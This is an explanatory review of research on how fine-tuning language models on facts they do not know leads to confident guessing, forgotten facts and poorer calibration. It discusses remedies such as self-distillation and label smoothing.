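These methods change the length and wording of the answers as well as the share of unknown claims. To isolate the share, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They then chose which claims to keep in the answers, so that known claims made up all, half or none of the claims that require knowledge:

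| Known share | Claims per training answer | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Unknown claims in the answers change what the model does. All three sets contain the same number of refusals, but the model learned to decline biographies only when trained on ordinary answers within its knowledge. Perhaps it can't learn a pattern from the refusals when other examples answer questions beyond its knowledge.

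It is harder to tell how much more accurate the written biographies become, because the first model again left out more than 200 people, probably the most obscure. On WildHalu, where refusals were less common, the shares of supported claims were 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%.

On both tests, the models with 50% and 0% known claims barely differ, whereas in the PaLM experiments accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples learned. A set in which half the claims are unknown may already be enough to teach the model to guess. Answer length, which the researchers did not hold equal, may also explain the similarity. Shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors, so the short answers in the 0% set could have hidden some additional harm. Length can't easily explain the advantage of the 100% set, though, since its answers were the longest.

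The model trained on the original answers does not fit a simple trend either. About 79% of the claims in its data that require knowledge were known, yet only 36.0% of its biographical claims were supported, a lower share than for the models trained with 50% or 0% known claims. Its training set was larger, and GPT-5 mini had not rewritten the answers or added refusals, so one of these differences presumably matters as well.

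Another comparison comes closer to separating accuracy from refusals. With 100 refusals in the training data, Becker and colleagues tried the usual test for known claims and a stricter one that kept only 54% of the claims that require knowledge. The resulting models declined to write 66 and 65 biographies, respectively. The stricter test raised the share of claims that were supported from 43.9% to 49.8% and slightly increased their number. Its training answers were shorter, at 13.9 claims compared with 16.5, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a difference in the number of refusals can't explain the gain.

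### More data and later training

To test whether OASST1's 3,468 examples were too few, Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset. The supported share on biographies was 34.4%, slightly below the 36.0% with OASST1, and the model declined to write about only one person. On WildHalu, the supported share was slightly higher, at 79.1% compared with 76.6%. More SFT data doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself, although the datasets also differ in content.

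Later training stages had a larger effect. Becker and colleagues tested the versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that were released after each of three training stages. The supported share on biographies was 30.7% after SFT. It rose to 45.7% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and to 51.8% after reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

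Refusals also rose, from 9 to 200 and then to 229, so part of the improvement again comes from declining to write about some people. On WildHalu, where the three versions each declined at most 29 of 500 prompts, the supported share hardly changed (77.9%, 76.6% and 78.5%). But refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the later versions made more supported claims in total than the SFT version despite writing far fewer biographies.

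The same is true of Alibaba's fully trained version of Qwen 3 4B, which declined 243 biographies and still made 6,100 supported claims, about 1,000 more than the model trained on the original OASST1 answers. Alibaba used different data and several further stages of training, none of which a lightly fine-tuned model gets. It is unclear which of these helped.

### What removing claims costs

Wu and colleagues tested UNITcut more widely, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. Their 16 combinations of model and training data used different amounts of LFRQA, a set of long human answers from seven subject areas, with or without LIMA. Removing the uncertain claims raised the share of true claims on both biographies and WildHalu in every combination. With all of LFRQA and no LIMA, the share on biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama and from 49.6% to 54.4% for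 Qwen. These models trained for only three epochs, so early stopping alone would probably not have prevented the difference.

To measure informativeness, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the tested model's answer or that of a model fine-tuned on LIMA was more informative. A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. UNITcut lowered Llama's score in all 16 comparisons, by 6 to 18 points, but raised Qwen's in 11 of 16.

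The judge had instructions to ignore whether the answers were true. A biography full of invented dates and prizes could therefore count as highly informative, and some of the informativeness Llama lost may have been false details.

Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the original answers and adding a list of the claims the model was uncertain about. This left truthfulness and informativeness roughly unchanged, but the warnings barely distinguished false claims from true ones. The researchers averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Flagging claims at random would score 50%, and the fine-tuned models scored between 50% and 55%. Even with the best possible threshold, CCP rarely exceeded 65%, which suggests it is a weak guide to whether a claim is true.

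### When accurate outside answers help

Some results seem to contradict the idea that facts from outside the model make it less accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes experiments with three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on texts from Wikipedia or on the models' own answers, using biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. They kept the number of claims per training text equal, and from the models' own answers they selected either random claims or claims that Wikipedia supports. The table gives the share of supported claims on new subjects:

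| Task and model | Before further training | Wikipedia texts | Own answers, random claims | Own answers, supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6% | 54.9% | 53.4% | 69.5% |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5% | 36.2% | 43.3% | 57.8% |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6% | 32.9% | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6% | 34.4% | 52.1% | 67.5% |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 50.9% |
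| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4% | 25.8% | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Medical, Mistral | 34.6% | 56.8% | 41.1% | 60.9% |
| Medical, Gemma | 43.6% | 44.1% | 47.9% | 54.6% |
| Medical, Llama 2 | 33.2% | 48.9% | 41.2% | 57.9% |

In seven of the nine cases, training on Wikipedia texts raised the share of supported claims, sometimes by a lot. Much of this gain probably comes from the models writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the model declined 27% of the prompts. Training it on random claims from its own answers, without checking whether they were true, improved its biographies almost as much.

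The fairest comparison is between Wikipedia texts and supported claims from the model's own answers, because both are largely accurate and have the same length. The supported claims did better in all nine cases, by 4 to 33 points. This fits the idea that familiarity matters, although nobody measured directly which Wikipedia claims the models knew. For Mistral and Llama 2, Wikipedia texts still did better on medical definitions than random claims from the models' own answers, so accuracy matters too.

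The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a claim was true, and kept the claims that passed. This filter usually worked better than checking against Wikipedia, even though it let more false claims into the training data. With it, Mistral reached 76.6% on biographies. But the claims that passed only this filter tended to be less detailed, so part of the gain may come from training the model to make vaguer statements.

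*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) is less favourable to relying on the model's own answers. It compares fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from a model of the same size with fine-tuning it on answers from a 13-billion-parameter model. After one epoch, the model trained on the larger model's answers gave 1,168 wrong replies to the 17,524 test questions, compared with 675 for the one trained on the same-size model's answers. But it also gave more correct replies, 8,390 compared with 7,205, because it said "I don't know" less often. That might be a reasonable trade-off for someone who mainly wants correct answers. The increase in wrong replies is also uncertain, since their number ranged from 426 to 1,072 over five epochs of training on the smaller model's answers.

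### Fine-tuning on scientific text

Developers often fine-tune a model on a specialised field, hoping to make it more reliable there. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared seven scientific models with the general models they were based on. Each model wrote paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts without access to documents. The median share of claims supported by a survey paper on the subject was 63.2% for the scientific models and 66.7% for the general ones.

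This difference is small and varies between models. The supported share fell by two to seven points in five of the seven pairs but hardly changed in the two SciTulu models. OpenScholar, another scientific model, scored lower against survey papers and higher when the researchers checked its claims by web search. Invented references were a more consistent problem, as all seven scientific models scored worse than their general counterparts on citing publications that exist.

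Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that scientific fine-tuning makes models less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. Both changes hold on average, but the change in wording is tiny (from 4.84 to 4.87 on a six-point scale). The change in internal confidence, measured by the probabilities a model gives its own tokens, depends on model size. Confidence fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger pairs.

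The automatic scores are doubtful in this setting. In a small human study, the check against survey papers matched people's judgements on 61% of claims, barely better than chance given how common each label was. The web-based check matched on 69%, but the human judges had used the same search results. Two judges agreed on only 72% of claims.

The scientific models also differ in training data and method, and nobody sorted their training claims into known and unknown. Unfamiliar facts could therefore explain their lower scores, but so could forgetting or errors in the scientific texts. Becker and colleagues' experiments link unknown claims to hallucination more directly, but they don't show whether the base model would have got the false claims right. Kaplan and colleagues attribute such errors to forgetting, whereas Becker and colleagues emphasise learned guessing.

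## Learned guessing or overwritten facts

Researchers have proposed several reasons why training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it less accurate. The model might learn to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. The new facts might also interfere with facts the model had already stored, or take up the space used to store them. Each explanation implies that accuracy will drop on different questions, so experiments can at least partly tell them apart.

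### The argument for learned guessing

The argument starts from a mismatch between what the writer of an example answer knows and what the model has learned. A writer who knows that Benedict is in Hubbard County says so without any sign of doubt. The training loss depends only on how well the model predicts those words, so replying "I don't know" doesn't lower it. If the model can't recall the county, it can still lower its loss by spreading its probability over plausible places and copying the confident phrasing. After many such examples, it should give a specific answer to any similar question, even when that answer is a guess.

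The opposite mismatch can also occur. If an author answers "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the same loss trains the model to withhold the fact.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made this case in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that supervised learning is not enough to avoid hallucination. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, asked why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations, and raised the same concern about new facts. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a developer can score a wrong answer lower than a refusal. The model then does best by answering only when it is likely to be right.

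Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the models had probably learned to guess, giving answers with no basis in their existing knowledge, because accuracy also fell on kinds of question outside the training set. Facts about locations that were new to the models, for example, have little to do with questions about founders.

But "learned guessing" could mean that a model learns to guess instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, or that it learns to guess even when it does know. Only the second would explain the result about founders, because accuracy can't fall on questions the model was already getting wrong.

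### Answers to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does when it lacks the answer. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used the base model's attempts at each question to measure how familiar the question was.

Their hypothesis is that a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training example, but can easily learn which answers such examples usually have. It then makes the same "blind guess" on every unfamiliar question. They define this guess as the single distribution *P* over answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

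*P*_unf = arg min over *P* of Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the target answer of unfamiliar example *i* and *L* is the loss. In SFT, the best *P* gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples.

The researchers checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, all four letters were equally common as answers. In another, this was true only for familiar questions, and the target for unfamiliar ones was B half the time and C half the time. On those unfamiliar examples, a model that always splits its probability evenly between B and C has an average loss of about 0.69, compared with 1.39 for one that spreads it evenly over all four letters. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even mixture moved towards equal probabilities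 for all four letters, while the other moved towards half B and half C.

A similar experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. When every training example had its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar examples, gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they weren't matched to unfamiliar questions, and how often it refused did not depend on how familiar the question was. These results may also help explain why Becker and colleagues' model learned to decline biographies only when its other training answers stayed within its knowledge.

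Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When a refusal also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0, the model increasingly declined to answer them. Under this rule, answering beats refusing on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

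Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also guess when they lack the relevant facts. Kang and colleagues trained one on answers from GPT-3.5, some of which probably earned high scores for facts that the reward model hadn't learned. It then greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar subjects. They trained another on answers from Llama 2, the model it was built on, so answers about unfamiliar subjects mostly had low scores, and this reward model did not overrate them. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model raised the share of true claims in biographies to 64%, compared with 53% with the first and 47% after SFT alone. For film and book plots, the shares were 80%, 54% and 45%. The model trained with the second reward model made at least as many true claims as the SFT model, so it did not improve just by making fewer claims.

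These experiments are good evidence that the training answers control a model's output when it hasn't learned the answer to a question. They don't explain why it would lose facts it had learned, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues attribute forgotten facts to interference. A model turns each name into a *representation*, a long list of numbers, and similar names tend to get similar lists. Training that changes how the model responds to one name may also change how it responds to similar ones. On this account, training on new facts should do the most damage to existing facts about subjects with similar representations.

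To test this, the researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 up to a million invented facts, each giving the country a place is in. In one version, they made up place names by combining pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. In another, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions used the same question wording, real country names as answers, and training method.

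The model learned all the new facts in both versions. When the training set had a million places with name-like labels, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. When the places had identifiers instead, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every training set size. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or identifiers made little difference, so the loss depended mainly on how the places were named.

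The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's representations of these names were to its representations of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, the losses followed the same order:

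| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training on identifiers did less harm than training on invented cities. This is strong evidence against one form of learned guessing, in which training a model to state unfamiliar facts is enough to make it ignore what it knows.

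The model could still be learning to guess, but only on questions that resemble the ones with unknown answers. "Bergadena" looks like an ordinary city, so the habit could spread to questions about Milan, whereas "Loc_fcfb46ee" is easy to tell apart from any real place. This would produce the same order of losses and fit the finding by Dang and colleagues that damage spreads mainly through similar wording.

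The results also count against the idea that new facts crowd out old ones. If the model had run out of capacity, learning a million identifiers should have caused about as much forgetting as learning a million invented cities. But the test may not have come near the model's limit. Choosing one of roughly 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers amount to about one megabyte, which is small for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity might still matter with far more new facts.

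### How Bergadena could affect Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model of memory. Each place *x* has a *key*, a vector *k*ₓ that the language model computes from the name, and each country *y* has an output vector *u*_y. The memory is a matrix *W*, which adds up one term for every stored fact:

*W* = Σ *u*_answer(*x*) *k*ₓᵀ

The model scores country *y* for place *x* as *s*_y(*x*) = *u*_yᵀ*Wk*ₓ and answers with the highest-scoring country, which should be Italy for Milan.

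A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds another term to *W*. This changes the score of country *y* for Milan by

*η* ⟨*u*_y, *u*_Greece − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_Bergadena, *k*_Milan⟩

where *η* is the learning rate, and *ū* is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each country for Bergadena. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Milan appears only in the overlap between the two keys. If the overlap is close to zero, the new fact leaves Milan almost untouched.

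Suppose all keys have length 1 and one training step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.5. With an overlap of 0.7, the same step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.35. If Italy started 2 points ahead and its own score didn't change, Greece would lead after six steps. With an overlap of 0.05, each step would add 0.025, and Greece would need more than 80 steps to take the lead. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could start placing Milan in Greece without being trained on any examples about Milan.

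In a real training set, the new places belong to many countries, so their effects partly cancel out. Under some further assumptions, Kaplan and colleagues obtain

probability of forgetting ≈ *g*(*m* ÷ (*η*√(*S*/*d*))), with *S* = *M* × average squared overlap

where *m* is the right answer's lead over its closest rival, *M* is the number of new facts, *d* is the length of the vectors and *g* is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely with more new facts or more overlap, and less likely when the right answer has a large lead. This fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions, where the lead is presumably small.

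The formula correctly orders the four kinds of name in the table, but it can go wrong when the number of facts also changes. If the measured similarity of 0.45 is the overlap, a million identifiers give an *S* of at least 200,000. Ten thousand invented cities can't give more than 10,000, since a squared similarity is never above 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the cities caused a drop of 10.3. The measured similarity is probably a poor measure of the overlap that matters, perhaps because all names share features unrelated to being a city.

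The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, although Kaplan and colleagues measured them and found that they move. The researchers describe the account as qualitative, and it is better used to explain how interference could work than to calculate its size.

### Remedies as tests

Kaplan and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting, and the methods that worked give further clues to its cause. One was to train only part of the model and freeze the rest. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward layers in particular to stored facts.

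The other main method was *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on familiar facts, enough to learn the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained on familiar and unknown facts together, with the loss

loss = ordinary SFT loss + *λ* × divergence from the teacher

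where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's.

For comparison, they tried four methods that restrict the parameters instead of the outputs. Weight decay pulls all parameters towards zero. An L2 penalty discourages all changes from an earlier version, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) mainly protects parameters that seem important for known facts. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows the final results on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on known facts had peaked at about 93%:

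| Method | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| L2 penalty | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The attention-only model was trained on the same unknown answers as the others but learned almost none of them, and it forgot very little. Forgetting therefore requires the model to learn the unknown facts, not just to be trained to state them. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that unknown examples did almost no harm before the model had learned them. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results, and the model forgot more when it learned more of the new facts.

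It is less clear how well freezing works on larger models. In an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention parameters still causes forgetting, and that only training a single component of the attention layers prevents it. This contradicts the table's result for the smaller model, and they don't explain the difference.

Self-distillation is more informative about capacity, because the model learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT. These results suggest that learning new facts doesn't have to displace old ones. Self-distillation helped the larger models similarly, and they ended 2 to 3 points below their control runs instead of 11 to 12.

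The researchers also measured how far the representations of known places moved, in cosine distance, while the model learned 10,000 invented cities. With ordinary SFT, they moved about 5% in the first epoch and eventually about 11%. With self-distillation, the movement stayed at around 5%, the same as when the model learned random identifiers. The extra movement with SFT seems to accompany the forgetting, as expected under the interference account.

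In a further test, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, no better than ordinary SFT. The most likely tokens include the rival answers, such as Greece for Milan, so it makes sense that preserving their relative scores prevents errors.

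However, self-distillation doesn't isolate interference as neatly as the experiment with names does. It penalizes changes in the model's outputs, so it would also restrain a learned habit of guessing. The result fits interference well, but a guessing habit that spreads between similar questions could also explain it.

### Which errors each account explains

Counting forgotten facts and unsupported guesses separately resolves much of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues measure only forgotten facts, which interference explains better than learned guessing does. Interference predicts which names cause damage and explains why more names cause more damage. Learned guessing can match these predictions only if we also assume that the habit of guessing stays within similar questions.

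The same results don't refute learned guessing on questions whose answers the model never knew. The attention-only model kept nearly all its old facts but still got 99% of the unknown training questions wrong. Nothing in its training taught it to decline, so most of its replies to those questions were presumably unsupported guesses. Keeping its old facts would not help a user who asked it about Benedict. Kang and colleagues' experiments test this case directly and show that changing the answers to unfamiliar examples changes what the model says.

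Interference also explains the drop on questions about founders less well. Kaplan and colleagues' name experiments used only one kind of question, so they don't show that new facts about places can disturb facts about companies. The drop was much smaller on new kinds of question than on familiar ones. This would be expected if interference were weaker between less related facts, but a general habit of guessing could also contribute.

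A fairly simple experiment could distinguish learned guessing from overwritten facts. Researchers could take a model that sometimes declines to answer, train it on random identifiers, and then ask it about real places it never knew. If it declined less often but kept its old facts, it would have learned to guess without forgetting. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. Until one does, it seems reasonable to assume that both processes occur and to use a separate remedy for each, since protecting old facts doesn't teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know.

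### Facts that remain stored

A model that gives the wrong country for Milan might still have the right one stored but fail to retrieve it, so "forgotten" may be too strong a word. Kaplan and colleagues accept this possibility, and their memory formula suggests it. In that formula, training adds a new term to *W* without removing the old term that links Milan to Italy. The model answers Greece because Greece now scores higher than Italy.

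In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish storage from recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave a model the source text leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing part. A fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. A fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four.

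By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. Many of these failures involved obscure subjects. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage was only 5 points lower for facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages than for facts from the most-read ones (94.5% vs. 99.5%), but immediate recall of stored facts was 21 points lower (63.3% vs. 84.6%).

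In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall immediately. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that were not stored. The questions need no chain of deductions, so reasoning probably helps a model retrieve the fact rather than work it out.

Calderon and colleagues tested only finished models, with no comparison from before fine-tuning, so their results show that recall failures are common but not whether fine-tuning causes them. Their method would still suit the question well. A researcher could take the facts that a fine-tuned model no longer gives, supply the source text or let the model reason first, and count how many it then gives.

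Dang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that many would. They measured how much attention their models gave to a person's name when producing the first token of a fact about that person. Training on unknown facts weakened this attention, and accuracy fell with it. This is only a correlation, but a model that relies less on the name and more on the surrounding words could still store a fact and answer as if it were guessing.

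Adding familiar examples at the end of training strengthened the attention again and restored much of the accuracy. Those examples did not include the people in the test questions, so they could not have retaught the model the missing facts. If accuracy had already fallen before they were added, as the runs on unknown facts suggest, many of the facts must have survived the training.

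## Calibration after fine-tuning on few or imitated examples

A model that guesses or forgets does less harm if it sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong, because readers can check the doubtful answers and rely on the rest. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

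### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

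In this invented test, 20 answers fall into three bins:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 25 points |
| 65% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 5 points |
| 35% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 15 points, and a perfectly calibrated model would score zero. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so the slightly underconfident answers in the last row raise the error just as overconfident ones would.

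A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and gives each option a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, got almost exactly this result when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solely to reduce its calibration error. Its ECE fell to 0.02 points, but its accuracy was 24.8%.

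Calibration can also change while accuracy barely changes. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the same data with two different losses. The two versions had accuracies of 53.3% and 53.1% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but their ECEs were 34.1 and 2.0 points.

A model with good accuracy and a low ECE may still not help a reader find its errors. If it is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some researchers therefore separately measure how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones.

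### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model gives its tokens, a percentage it states, or the tone of its prose. A model asked where Benedict is might give "Texas" a token probability of 30%, state 90% confidence when prompted for a percentage, and write "Benedict is in Texas" without a hedge.

Token probability is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of each answer letter by the total for all four letters and take the highest result as the model's confidence. For longer answers, researchers may average the log probabilities of the tokens, or generate several answers and check how much they agree.

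A stated percentage is part of the generated text, so fine-tuning can change it without making the token probabilities more reliable. Most users see the model's confidence through its tone, but computing an expected calibration error for tone requires deciding what percentage a firm sentence implies. The different kinds of confidence can also diverge, as internal confidence and wording did on average in Abu Ahmad and colleagues' scientific models.

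### The expected direction of the error

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and is fine-tuned on demonstrations in which every answer is firm. If it copies that tone, it will give 100 firm answers, of which 60 are right (ignoring lucky guesses). A reader who takes a firm answer to be 95% certain will overestimate the model's accuracy by 35 percentage points. This can happen even if fine-tuning erases none of the model's knowledge, because the model copies the firmness of a writer whose knowledge it doesn't share.

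Demonstrations that sometimes admit doubt are of limited help, because the doubts reflect the writer's knowledge rather than the model's. Suppose the model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and the writer hedges on 10 of the 40 it can't answer. If the model copies those hedges perfectly, it still gives 90 firm answers, of which 60 (67%) are right. To make the firm answers reliable, the writer would have to hedge on all 40. Hedging on questions that the model could answer would make it underconfident.

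The prediction for token probabilities is less clear. On unfamiliar questions, Kang and colleagues' models gave each possible answer a probability roughly in line with how common it was. So a little SFT could make a model sound overconfident while leaving its token probabilities fairly well calibrated.

Repeated passes over the training data weaken this protection. Once a model has memorised the training answers, it can keep lowering the loss by raising their probabilities towards 100%. If it becomes nearly as certain on new questions without knowing the answers, its token probabilities become overconfident too. Calibration error should therefore grow with more epochs, which is a concern for small training sets because developers often repeat them many times.

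### Measurements after supervised fine-tuning

Base models are often well calibrated before fine-tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) as earlier evidence that pretrained models can be well calibrated. They also tested the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On next-token prediction, every size had an ECE below 10 points. On MMLU, accuracy was only slightly above chance at every size, but ECE fell steadily as the models grew.

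To see what SFT changes, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for three epochs on either Alpaca's GPT-generated answers or OpenAssistant's human-written ones. They had 11,000 OpenAssistant pairs and sampled the two datasets to the same size. They measured token probability on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally raised the expected calibration error (ECE), which grew over later epochs, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but then quickly got worse. This fits the prediction that overconfidence comes with memorisation. Training with LoRA kept the increase in ECE much smaller.

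Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse calibration after fine-tuning on Alpaca to a lack of variety in its examples. These grew out of 175 seed tasks and form tight clusters by meaning, whereas thousands of volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. But Alpaca's answers also came from a stronger model, and the researchers didn't vary diversity separately from the source of the answers, so either the lack of variety or the imitation could explain the difference.

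Huang and colleagues' results make imitation look less likely as the main cause. They fine-tuned three base models on Alpaca, Tülu 3 and OpenHermes, and measured token probability on MMLU. OpenHermes also consists largely of answers generated by GPT models. The last column shows the results with *label smoothing*, which sets the target probability of the correct token at about 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary:

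| Base model | Training data | Accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 63.8% | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tülu 3 | 65.1% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes | 65.4% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 57.9% | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Tülu 3 | 60.0% | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 60.2% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 34.3 | 12.5 |
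| Gemma 2 2B | Tülu 3 | 53.3% | 34.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 54.1% | 35.3 | 1.6 |

For Llama and Mistral, Alpaca gave the largest calibration error and OpenHermes the smallest. Training on another model's outputs therefore doesn't always cause poor calibration, although the datasets also differ in size and content. For Gemma, the choice of dataset made almost no difference.

Label smoothing reduced the error in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one point at most. It removes the incentive to push probabilities to 100%, so its success supports the idea that this incentive causes much of the overconfidence. It helped much less on the smaller Llama 3 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probabilities enough to become very overconfident.

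### Very small training sets

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests smaller training sets more directly. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on translation, questions about a passage, and mathematics. They varied the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 and applied 12 confidence measures, some based on token probabilities and others on agreement between repeated answers.

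The researchers used the prediction-rejection ratio instead of ECE. It measures how quickly average quality rises as one discards the least confident answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, but in only 13 when the researchers kept the number of training steps equal. Part of the apparent effect of dataset size therefore comes from the amount of training.

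The ranking was worse after SFT than before it in 112 combinations and better in 104. The researchers conclude that calibration changes unpredictably, but the near-even split may partly come from how they scored the measures. Entropy measures uncertainty, so it should fall when confidence rises. Yet the changes for average token probability and average token entropy are almost exact opposites (+0.209 and −0.208 for BART on translation, for instance). This suggests that the researchers scored high entropy as high confidence, which would make an improvement in one measure count as a deterioration in the other.

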